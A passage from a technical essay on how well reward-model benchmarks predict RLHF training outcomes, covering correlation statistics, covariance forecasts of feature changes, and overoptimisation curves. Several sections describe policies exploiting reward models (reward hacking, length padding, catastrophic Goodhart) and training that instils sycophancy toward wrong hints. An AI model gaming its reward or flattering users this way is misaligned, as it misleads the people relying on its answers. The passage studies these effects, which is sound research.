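J is the average gold reward of a policy's answers, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the proxy, and π* is a policy trained directly on the gold reward with the same settings. If the starting policy averages 1.0, the policy trained on the proxy 2.5 and the policy trained on the gold reward 3.0, the ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, so training on the proxy achieved three quarters of the gain from training on the gold reward. A negative ratio would mean that training on the proxy made the policy worse.

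The ratio's name can mislead, because a higher ratio means better performance. Wen and colleagues introduce it as an estimate of regret, the performance lost by using an imperfect reward model, but regret falls as performance improves. In the example, the regret would be 0.25. A positive correlation between accuracy and the ratio therefore means that more accurate reward models tend to produce better trained models.

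The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policy from the most accurate reward model against its competitors and averaged the reciprocal of that rank. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. It would have been 0.50 if that policy had always ranked second.

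Best-of-N is easier to predict because it changes the policy less than PPO does. Keeping the best of 16 answers makes any answer at most 16 times as probable as before. PPO has no such limit, and Wen and colleagues ran it without a KL penalty, so the policy could move far from the answers on which they had measured accuracy.

Malik and colleagues found an even stronger relation for best-of-N with RewardBench 2, in which a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four on most prompts. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt, with prompts taken from seven other benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on those benchmarks was 0.87. They used a fairly weak policy to write the answers because stronger ones got so many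 of the 16 right that choosing among them with a reward model could improve the results only a little.

A reward model that does well in best-of-N may still do badly in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model with several alternatives, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Two of the alternatives performed about as well as the conventional model in best-of-N, but in PPO training both quickly degraded because the policy learned to exploit them.

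The most useful test pairs also differ between the two methods. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold reward and drew the better and worse answer in each pair from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the better answer came from the middle and the worse one from lower down. It predicted PPO results best when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. PPO pushes the policy towards highly rated answers, so the reward model's ability to tell good answers from very good ones matters more.

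In Wen and colleagues' experiment, drawing all the test answers from the policy to be trained raised the correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. Collecting five answers to each prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy slightly in both cases, from about 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.67. But when the researchers held the number of human comparisons constant, the extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO.

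All these numbers are weakened by the study's use of random label flips, which make reward models noisier, while reward models in actual use also differ in their systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers. A policy can exploit a consistent bias much more easily than random noise. The correlation of 0.61 for PPO may therefore overstate how well the scores would help someone choose between reward models from different developers.

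### A plateau, and a penalty for mismatched base models

Malik and colleagues come closer to that situation in their PPO experiments. They trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine benchmarks. The policy scored 54.1 before this training. A version trained with DPO on the preference data used for many of the reward models scored 60.3.

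| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but with deliberately poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same model family as the policy, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

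RewardBench 2 identified the very bad reward models, but above a score of about 50, a higher score did not lead to a better trained policy. The nine matched reward models differed by 19 points on the benchmark, while the policies trained on them differed by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine.

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the most surprising results. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, yet PPO with the top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The two base models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, are closely related, since both derive from Llama 3.1 8B. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a lower KL penalty. Training a reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also worsened the PPO results, but by less.

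Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading that reward model. This is sensible advice for a setup like theirs, but the evidence that a mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy's always does harm comes from only three reward models and one policy. In PPE, a reward model from the InternLM2 family produced the third-best Llama policy, 26 points above the starting policy. The mismatch may have mattered less there because PPE used DPO, where the reward model only labels a fixed set of answers.

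The plateau also depends on when one measures the policy. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so a policy that peaked and then deteriorated could look as good as one that kept its gains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a reward model that had been trained to judge answers after some reasoning peaked at an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. An off-the-shelf judge without that training had brought its policy to 542 by the same step. The trained judge therefore looks better if the tester compares peaks, but worse if the tester compares policies at step 460. The peak is the relevant measurement for a developer who can monitor quality during training and stop there. Other developers should compare policies after a fixed number of steps.

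### Metrics that use more than the final choice

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong choice equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors hardly affect training. Algorithms such as GRPO compare each score with the policy's average for that prompt, so training tends to suppress answers that score below average. Misranking two such answers therefore does little damage.

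Their harm-aware accuracy therefore doesn't count an error if the dispreferred answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose that average is 2.0, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the dispreferred one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the dispreferred answer had scored 2.6, harm-aware accuracy would count the mistake too, because training would then reinforce a bad answer. However, the tester has to sample from each new policy to estimate its average score.

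Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models, three times for each combination. Another reward model provided the gold standard. They mainly used RLOO, a training algorithm that needs less computing power than PPO, and saw similar results with GRPO. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The results were much the same when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used another set of prompts or gold standard, or had a GPT model judge the policies.

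These correlations are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The difference fits the earlier concern about flipped labels. Shang and colleagues used existing reward models from various sources, which presumably differ in many ways besides the amount of noise.

Generative reward models explain their choices, which provides another source of evidence. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which chose the right answer about equally often on three benchmarks: 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human votes. Lai and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO against each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving only with Qwen3-14B, and its quality collapsed with RRM-32B.

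The judges' explanations differed far more than their choices. In one example from the paper, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but cites the sympathetic reply's bulleted list as the reason. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write bulleted lists. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an unsound explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

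The researchers turned this into a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which the judge makes the right choice for the right reason. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's score is 74.7% × (1 − 0.590), or 30.6%, and Qwen3-14B's is 44.5%. Across the judges used for training, the fidelity score had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the average quality of the resulting policies, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy, which the paper calls label accuracy. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

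Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. In two of the three benchmarks, it was told which answer had won before it wrote the explanations. The fidelity score may therefore partly measure how closely a judge's reasons resemble Gemini's. People who repeated the matching task on 53 examples mostly agreed with Gemini, but that doesn't test whether the reference explanations captured the original annotators' reasons. The training runs penalised answers that were much longer than a reference answer, so the correlations may not hold without that penalty.

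A benchmark may also predict poorly because it tests the wrong skill. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of generally good answers in which only one meets a particular user's needs. They used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from a small Qwen policy, and then to train that policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model judged the results against each user's requirements. Scores on the new benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. The correlations for two older personalised benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14.

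More recent studies with GRPO tend to compare one new method with a few older ones, without calculating a correlation. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained three Qwen policies with GRPO on rewards from several methods of writing rubrics, and reported that its own method, which had also done better offline, gave the best policies overall. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics during training and GPT-4.1 judged the final policies, so some of the gain could reflect preferences that the two models share. It is encouraging that the same method came first offline and after training, but that doesn't show how well the offline score would predict the ranking of the other methods.

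### How uncertain these correlations are

The correlation of 0.77 from PPE sounds convincing until one calculates its uncertainty. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, first transforms the correlation r:

z = ½ · log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n reward models, Fisher's z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77, z is 1.02, and with nine reward models the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. PPE's accuracy metric may therefore be an excellent predictor of training results or a poor one.

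More votes would hardly have helped, because the Arena scores were already reliable. The scores of the nine policies have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the error in each is about 5 points, which implies a reliability of around 0.92. The experiment needed more reward models. If the correlation stayed at 0.77, it would take 21 reward models to bring the lower end of the confidence interval above 0.5.

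| Study | Offline score | Optimisation | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on users' votes | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, matched reward models only | RewardBench 2 | PPO | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Lai and colleagues | Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 | PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
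| Lai and colleagues | Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 | PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (Spearman) | about −0.6 to 0.9 |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Calculating them this way treats the reward models as independent draws from a larger population, but the nine in PPE include two each from the Athene, InternLM2 and Skywork families. Many of the 113 in the best-of-16 test came from Malik and colleagues' own training runs, which combined a few base models with two datasets. Researchers also tend to report the best of many metrics. On the human votes alone, Frick and colleagues compared seven metrics in seven categories of prompt, and the highest of these 49 correlations, all based on the same nine policies, will be high partly by chance.

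Ma and colleagues give confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy and take them as evidence that their rankings are robust. Those intervals are narrow because each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand answer pairs. They don't reflect the main uncertainty, which comes from having only six reward models. About one in four random orderings of the six models would match the PPO results at least as well as Personalized RewardBench did.

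With so few points, a single reward model can change the result a lot. In Ma and colleagues' PPO test, most of the disagreement between benchmark accuracy and policy quality comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy but produced the second-best policy. Without it, the Spearman correlation would be 0.90 instead of 0.37. When RRM-32B is left out of Lai and colleagues' study, the correlation with policy quality among the other six judges is 0.81 for label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still predicts better, but its large advantage depends on one policy that collapsed. That policy can't be dismissed as an outlier, because testers want to foresee collapses, but the finding needs more examples of collapse before anyone can rely on it.

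The choice of correlation matters most in Malik and colleagues' PPO results. Across all 17 runs, RewardBench 2 scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with policy quality but a Spearman correlation of −0.04. The Pearson correlation is high largely because of one outlier, a sabotaged reward model with a benchmark score of 6.1 and a ruined policy. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, the Pearson correlation becomes −0.72, because the mismatched reward models combine high scores with weak policies.

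These figures are all calculated correctly, but some show whether the benchmark can detect a broken reward model, and others show whether it can rank the ones a developer might seriously consider. A tester should include a few bad reward models to check the first, then recalculate the correlation without them to check the second. Plotting the points and repeating the calculation with each reward model left out in turn takes minutes and would expose all the problems described here.

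### Agreement between benchmarks is a different matter

Benchmarks can rank reward models similarly and still all miss the same problem. Malik and colleagues compared five benchmarks on the same 17 reward models: RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. The correlations between them ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, yet all five missed the problem with mismatched reward models, those with the wrong base model or the wrong training prompts. On the original RewardBench, the five mismatched models took the top five places, but after PPO, their policies finished behind those of all nine matched models.

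The benchmarks have too much in common for their agreement to count as independent evidence. They all give a reward model fixed answers, mostly written by other language models, and check whether it picks the right one. None of them measures what happens when a policy is trained to write answers that score highly. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the benchmarks share a method, which accounts for part of their agreement.

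The agreement is also weaker than it appears. The three sabotaged reward models did badly on every benchmark, which raises all the correlations. Without them, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes falls from 0.89 to 0.46.

### From a correlation to a choice

A developer usually needs to pick one reward model, so the order of the others may not matter. Shang and colleagues measure the cost of a wrong pick directly:

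regret = 100 × (best gain − gain from the chosen reward model) / best gain

Unlike the normalised drop ratio, regret falls as the choice of reward model improves. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the best policy gained 6.6 points over the starting policy. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score would have gained 0.4 points, a regret of 94%. A developer who first excluded every reward model with a mismatched base model or mismatched prompts, then chose the highest-scoring one left, would have gained 5.7 points, a regret of 14%.

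In other studies, the top-scoring model trained the best policy even though the correlation between scores and policy quality was weak or uncertain. The most accurate reward model in PPE, Athene-RM-70B, produced the policy that users liked best. InternLM2-7B came first on Personalized RewardBench and also produced the best policy under PPO. In Lai and colleagues' study, the judge with the highest label accuracy on HelpSteer3 trained the best policy, so using the fidelity score would not have changed which judge was chosen.

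Choosing a reward model by label accuracy is riskier when the candidates' scores are close. A developer choosing between only RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B by label accuracy on HelpSteer3 would have picked RRM-32B, which scored 0.6 points higher but produced the policy that collapsed.

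## Predicting which behaviours training will change, and where the forecast fails

Two policies can be equally good on average even if one answers briefly and the other adds headings, lists and compliments. Before training, a developer can forecast changes in such features one at a time, using only a sample of the reference policy's answers and the reward model's scores for them.

### From the optimal policy to a forecast

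The forecast starts from the policy that exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty. That policy reweights every answer the reference policy might give:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Let f be any feature that one can count or rate in an answer, such as its length in tokens. The average of f under the new policy is its average under the reference policy with each answer weighted by exp(r/β). When scores vary little compared with β, this weight is close to 1 + r/β up to a constant factor, and substituting it gives

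change in the average of f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β

The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The tester calculates it among answers to the same prompt and then averages over prompts, because training changes how a policy answers a prompt but not which prompts it gets. If essay questions get longer answers and higher scores than factual ones, pooling all the prompts will produce a positive covariance between length and score, even if length makes no difference to the score within any single prompt.

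The formula is exact if the feature and the reward are jointly normal. Weighting a normal distribution of rewards by exp(r/β) raises its mean by Var(r)/β and doesn't change its variance. The feature's mean changes by this amount times the slope of its regression on reward, Cov(f, r)/Var(r), which gives Cov(f, r)/β.

Suppose length and reward have a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, with standard deviations of 60 tokens and 1 reward unit. Their covariance is 0.3 × 60 × 1 = 18. Dividing by β = 0.5 gives a forecast of 36 more tokens per answer.

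The same regression line applies to best-of-N, which has no β. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises length by 0.3 × 60 × 1.77, or about 32 tokens. Under both methods, answers grow by 18 tokens for each unit of reward gained. As long as the approximation holds, this ratio doesn't depend on β or on when the run stopped, so it is a convenient check on a real run.

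The approximation works best when optimisation changes the model only slightly. With β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the same figures imply 360 more tokens and an average reward 20 standard deviations above the starting point, which is further than any run gets. With such a small β, the covariance can still indicate the direction of each change and which changes will be largest, but the tester has to estimate the multiplier from an earlier run instead of using 1/β.

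### Features that rise without being rewarded

Training can increase a feature that the reward model gives no weight if the feature tends to occur with something that raises the score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for each list item and nothing for length. If the number of list items has a standard deviation of 5 and correlates 0.6 with length, the covariance of length with reward is 0.1 × 0.6 × 5 × 60, which is again 18. The forecast is still an increase of 36 tokens, although padding an answer would not raise its score.

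Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this can happen even when the reward is correct. They trained a small language model with a group-relative method on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. When training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When training hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or there were none, wrong hints in the test had almost no effect.

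When a question has four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so agreeing with it earns no extra reward. When the hint is right 50% of the time, agreement and reward are correlated. The model became sycophantic because of the training prompts, not because of an error in the reward. A tester therefore needs to calculate the covariance between agreement and reward on the prompts that training will use. A balanced set of test prompts could miss this correlation.

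Soubki and colleagues track these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. According to the equation, the change in a text feature's average over one update equals the covariance of the feature with ω, the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. Their estimates of the final change in sycophancy were within 0.033 of the measured values. But calculating ω requires the updated policy, so the equation accounts for a change only after it has happened. The forecast instead assumes that ω will be proportional to exp(r/β), and it fails when this assumption is wrong.

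### Comparing the forecast with a training run

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* contains the most careful test of the forecast so far. The researchers made eight edited copies of a reward model. They retrained each copy on pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, with the labels shifted to raise or lower that feature's score. The four features were headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. The researchers also trained a ninth copy, the control, on the same pairs without shifting the labels.

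Before the main runs, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from six partly trained policies and recorded their forecasts. They then trained each policy for 200 steps with each of the nine reward models. They compared every run with the control, because policies drift during training for reasons unrelated to the edit. The forecast for that difference uses the difference between the two reward models' scores:

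difference in the change of f ≈ κ · Cov(f, r_edited − r_control)

Here κ is a fitted multiplier that takes the place of 1/β. To compare tokens with list markers, the researchers expressed each change in within-prompt standard deviations. They checked whether the forecasts had the right sign, and how much of the change they explained:

explained share = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared observed changes)

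If length rises by 1.0 standard deviation and headings fall by 0.5, against forecasts of +0.8 and −0.2, the squared errors add up to 0.13 and the squared changes to 1.25. The explained share is therefore 1 − 0.13/1.25, or about 90%. A forecast of no change would have an explained share of zero.

The researchers set aside two edits that made answers so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the limit of 1,024 tokens. For the other six, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in all 20 cases where they agreed across the starting policies, and explained 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length. The fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49, about a quarter of the 200 that 1/β would give for these runs. In a harder test, the researchers kept these multipliers but replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, as a developer might. The forecasts still explained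 66% of the change.

The study also tested a more intuitive method, which deletes each feature from an answer, records how far the score falls, and combines these effects with the covariances among the features, as in the list-item example. This explained 50% of the change overall and 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance forecast. The method misses any feature that nobody thought to list. The effects also aren't additive. Removing headings and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing all three lowered it by 0.49. Deletion tests are still the right way to find out what a reward model responds to, but they predict a policy's behaviour poorly.

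A feature that has no covariance with reward should stay at about the same level during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which used the same kind of policy, found that sycophancy persisted but did not grow. The paper conjectures that sycophancy would grow under a reward model that rewarded agreement.

The size of a change is harder to forecast than its direction. When the researchers raised the score for formatting and trained with three values of β, the policies responded equally fast at first. According to the formula, quadrupling β should have cut the eventual response to a quarter, but it fell only by about half, from 7.4 to 3.9 extra formatting elements per answer. Something besides the KL penalty seems to have restrained the policy too, perhaps the limits on the size of each update. All of these experiments used one policy with 1.7 billion parameters, so a different system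 will probably need a new multiplier.

### How much of the early gains came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the reward gained in PPO came from longer answers. They trained reward models and policies on three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered at length), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Any gain within a band must come from something other than length, and the rest comes from the policy writing longer answers.

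| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Within-prompt length correlation of the reward model | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Non-length share implied by that correlation | 48% | 70% | 55% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting policy | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

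The implied shares come from the covariance forecast. If length and reward are jointly normal, the share of the reward gain due to length equals the square of their correlation. On WebGPT the correlation is 0.72, which leaves 1 − 0.72², or 48%, for everything else. PPO relied on length more than the forecast implied on all three datasets. One likely reason is that the formula assumes each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, whereas PPO changes weights that all answers share. A small change in the weights can lengthen the answers to every prompt, but improving their content takes different changes for different prompts.

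This comparison is rough, partly because the bands mix answers to different prompts. On WebGPT, the old and new answers also barely overlapped in length, so the 2% is based on few comparable answers. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the figure was 15%.

For the length-only runs, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave 1 to an answer of a target length and less to shorter or longer ones. Language-model judges rated the resulting policies about as highly as those from ordinary PPO. The judges may be biased towards long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because the length-only policy on WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition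 and pushed it towards more descriptive ones. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

Later results, such as those of *Where and What to Reward?*, don't support the conclusion that RLHF gains come mostly from longer answers. When the forecasting study switched to better reward models, length rose as predicted, but so did the gold reward, an average of the scores from two stronger reward models. Those models could share a bias towards long answers, so the rise is encouraging but not conclusive. The methods of Singhal and colleagues remain more useful than their percentages, which come from 7-billion-parameter models and 2023 preference datasets.

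### When quality falls while the score rises

Quality is also a feature of an answer, so a tester with a trusted measure of it can forecast how training will change it in the same way. Overoptimisation makes this forecast fail sooner than forecasts of length or formatting.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Instead of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

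They expressed the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score rose and then fell, following simple curves:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. On the first curve, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. Since best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, the peak corresponds to choosing among roughly 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

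In the jointly normal case, the covariance forecast for quality is a straight line in d. The a · d term in the best-of-N curve corresponds to that line, and the forecast omits the term with b. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data also reduced overoptimisation. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Runs with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given KL distance from the starting policy, so the penalty's effect was similar to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy a much greater KL distance than best-of-N for the same gain, so the two methods need different limits on that distance.

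These curves describe only the gap between a proxy and a gold model, and the gold model's labels can differ from what people want. The design has still proved useful, and several later studies have adopted it, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate preferences too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

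A short pilot run can be misleading about quality later in training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* also forecast the gap between the training reward model's score and the gold reward. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, with a similar reversal under GRPO. The forecasts of length and formatting still held then. A developer who had stopped after 30 steps would have picked the wrong edits. The order of the three better reward models did not reverse.

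The researchers traced part of the problem to edits that lowered the score for headings, after which policies moved unusually far from their starting point. In a follow-up experiment, they recalculated the covariance of formatting with reward after 400 steps. Under a reward model that gave formatting less credit, the pressure to remove formatting had doubled at one value of β and reversed at another. They recommend tracking the KL divergence and repeating the calculation at a checkpoint.

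Two training methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce policies of different quality. If a developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one, the formula for the optimum implies that k rounds with coefficient β are equivalent to one round with β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed this equivalence for the reward model's score, but found that the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than with a lower β.

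### Noise and heavy tails

Part of the shortfall in quality would occur even if a reward model's errors were random. Suppose that its score is real quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a high score is then likely to have been lucky as well as good. Gao and colleagues discuss this effect under its usual name, regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that measures lose their value as targets. The expected gain in quality is

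gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

When quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. In best-of-16, the score rises by 2.50 and quality by 1.25. The reward model's pairwise accuracy is still 75%, because the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Two normal variables with correlation ρ agree on the order of a random pair with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Under the same assumptions, only about a fifth of the gain is real at 65% accuracy, and about nine tenths is real at 90%.

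Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that held for ordinary answers breaks down for extreme ones. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, but the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data. They also describe a causal version. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to use length as a clue, and a policy can then write longer answers without adding information. Measuring accuracy on ordinary answers can't distinguish these kinds of error, which may be why Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy differed in how badly their policies were overoptimised.

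Rare but enormous errors are a separate danger, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against them. For example, a faulty reward model might give a score of 1,000 to an answer that the reference policy produces once in a million times, when normal scores are around 0. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08, so with β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.04 points. The average reward is high and the KL divergence is small, but the policy's other answers are no better than before.

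A reward model's error is heavy-tailed if large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially as they grow. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite, and the optimal policy that the forecast starts from does not exist. A sample of 16 answers per prompt will almost never include an answer with such an extreme error, so the measured covariance will look normal. Capping the scores limits how much a policy can gain from one error. Reading the highest-scoring answers during training is also worthwhile, because training may expose errors that the audit missed.

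### Reward scale and reward variance

Doubling every score doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so it doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, rank correlations or best-of-N. With a fixed KL penalty, however, it has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so the forecast of 36 more tokens becomes 72. Two reward models with identical benchmark results can therefore produce quite different policies under the same training settings.

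The forecasting study ran into this problem with RLOO, which compares each score with the average score of the other answers to the prompt but does not adjust for their spread. Three of the edited reward models had within-prompt spreads 1.27 to 1.56 times that of the control, and their policies wrote answers 134 tokens longer on average than the control's. When the researchers repeated the runs with equal spreads, the difference shrank to 68 tokens, partly because the control wrote slightly longer answers this time. The tester should therefore put the scores on the scale that training will use before calculating the covariance. For GRPO, this means dividing them by the spread within each group, as the algorithm does.

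Even a correctly scaled reward model can give almost identical scores to all the answers a policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is then slow, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance is the variance of the scores among the policy's answers to a prompt. The time needed to raise average quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of the average reward variance. If that variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times as long.

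An experiment tested the theory using a strong reward model as the true reward and five others trained on its labels. A sixth model preserved the order of the true reward's scores but shrank the gaps between them, so it was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked pairs of the policy's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, yet training on them raised the true reward considerably faster than training on the sixth. For the first few passes through the data, some of them did better than training on the true reward. With enough training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall.

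Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one training pass, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. Because there were only six reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation is wide, from 0.07 to 0.98. The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate model built to train slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

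High variance alone does not make a reward model good. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most for every policy, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's likely answers well and another's poorly. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' highest-scoring reward models did so little for a policy with a different base model. For best-of-N, by contrast, only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

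The covariance forecast accounts for both scale and variance because it multiplies the correlation by the standard deviation of the reward. If the scores hardly vary, it predicts hardly any change. But the initial variance may not last through training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a group of answers late in training, when the policy's answers have become more alike. GRPO then magnifies any small differences that remain, including accidental ones.

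### Designing a test around overoptimisation

Ordinary accuracy predicts overoptimisation poorly, and one response is to build benchmarks that predict it better. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared several benchmark designs. They recommended that the better and worse answers differ as little as possible except in correctness, that the benchmark compare many good answers with many bad ones, and that the answers come from a variety of language models.

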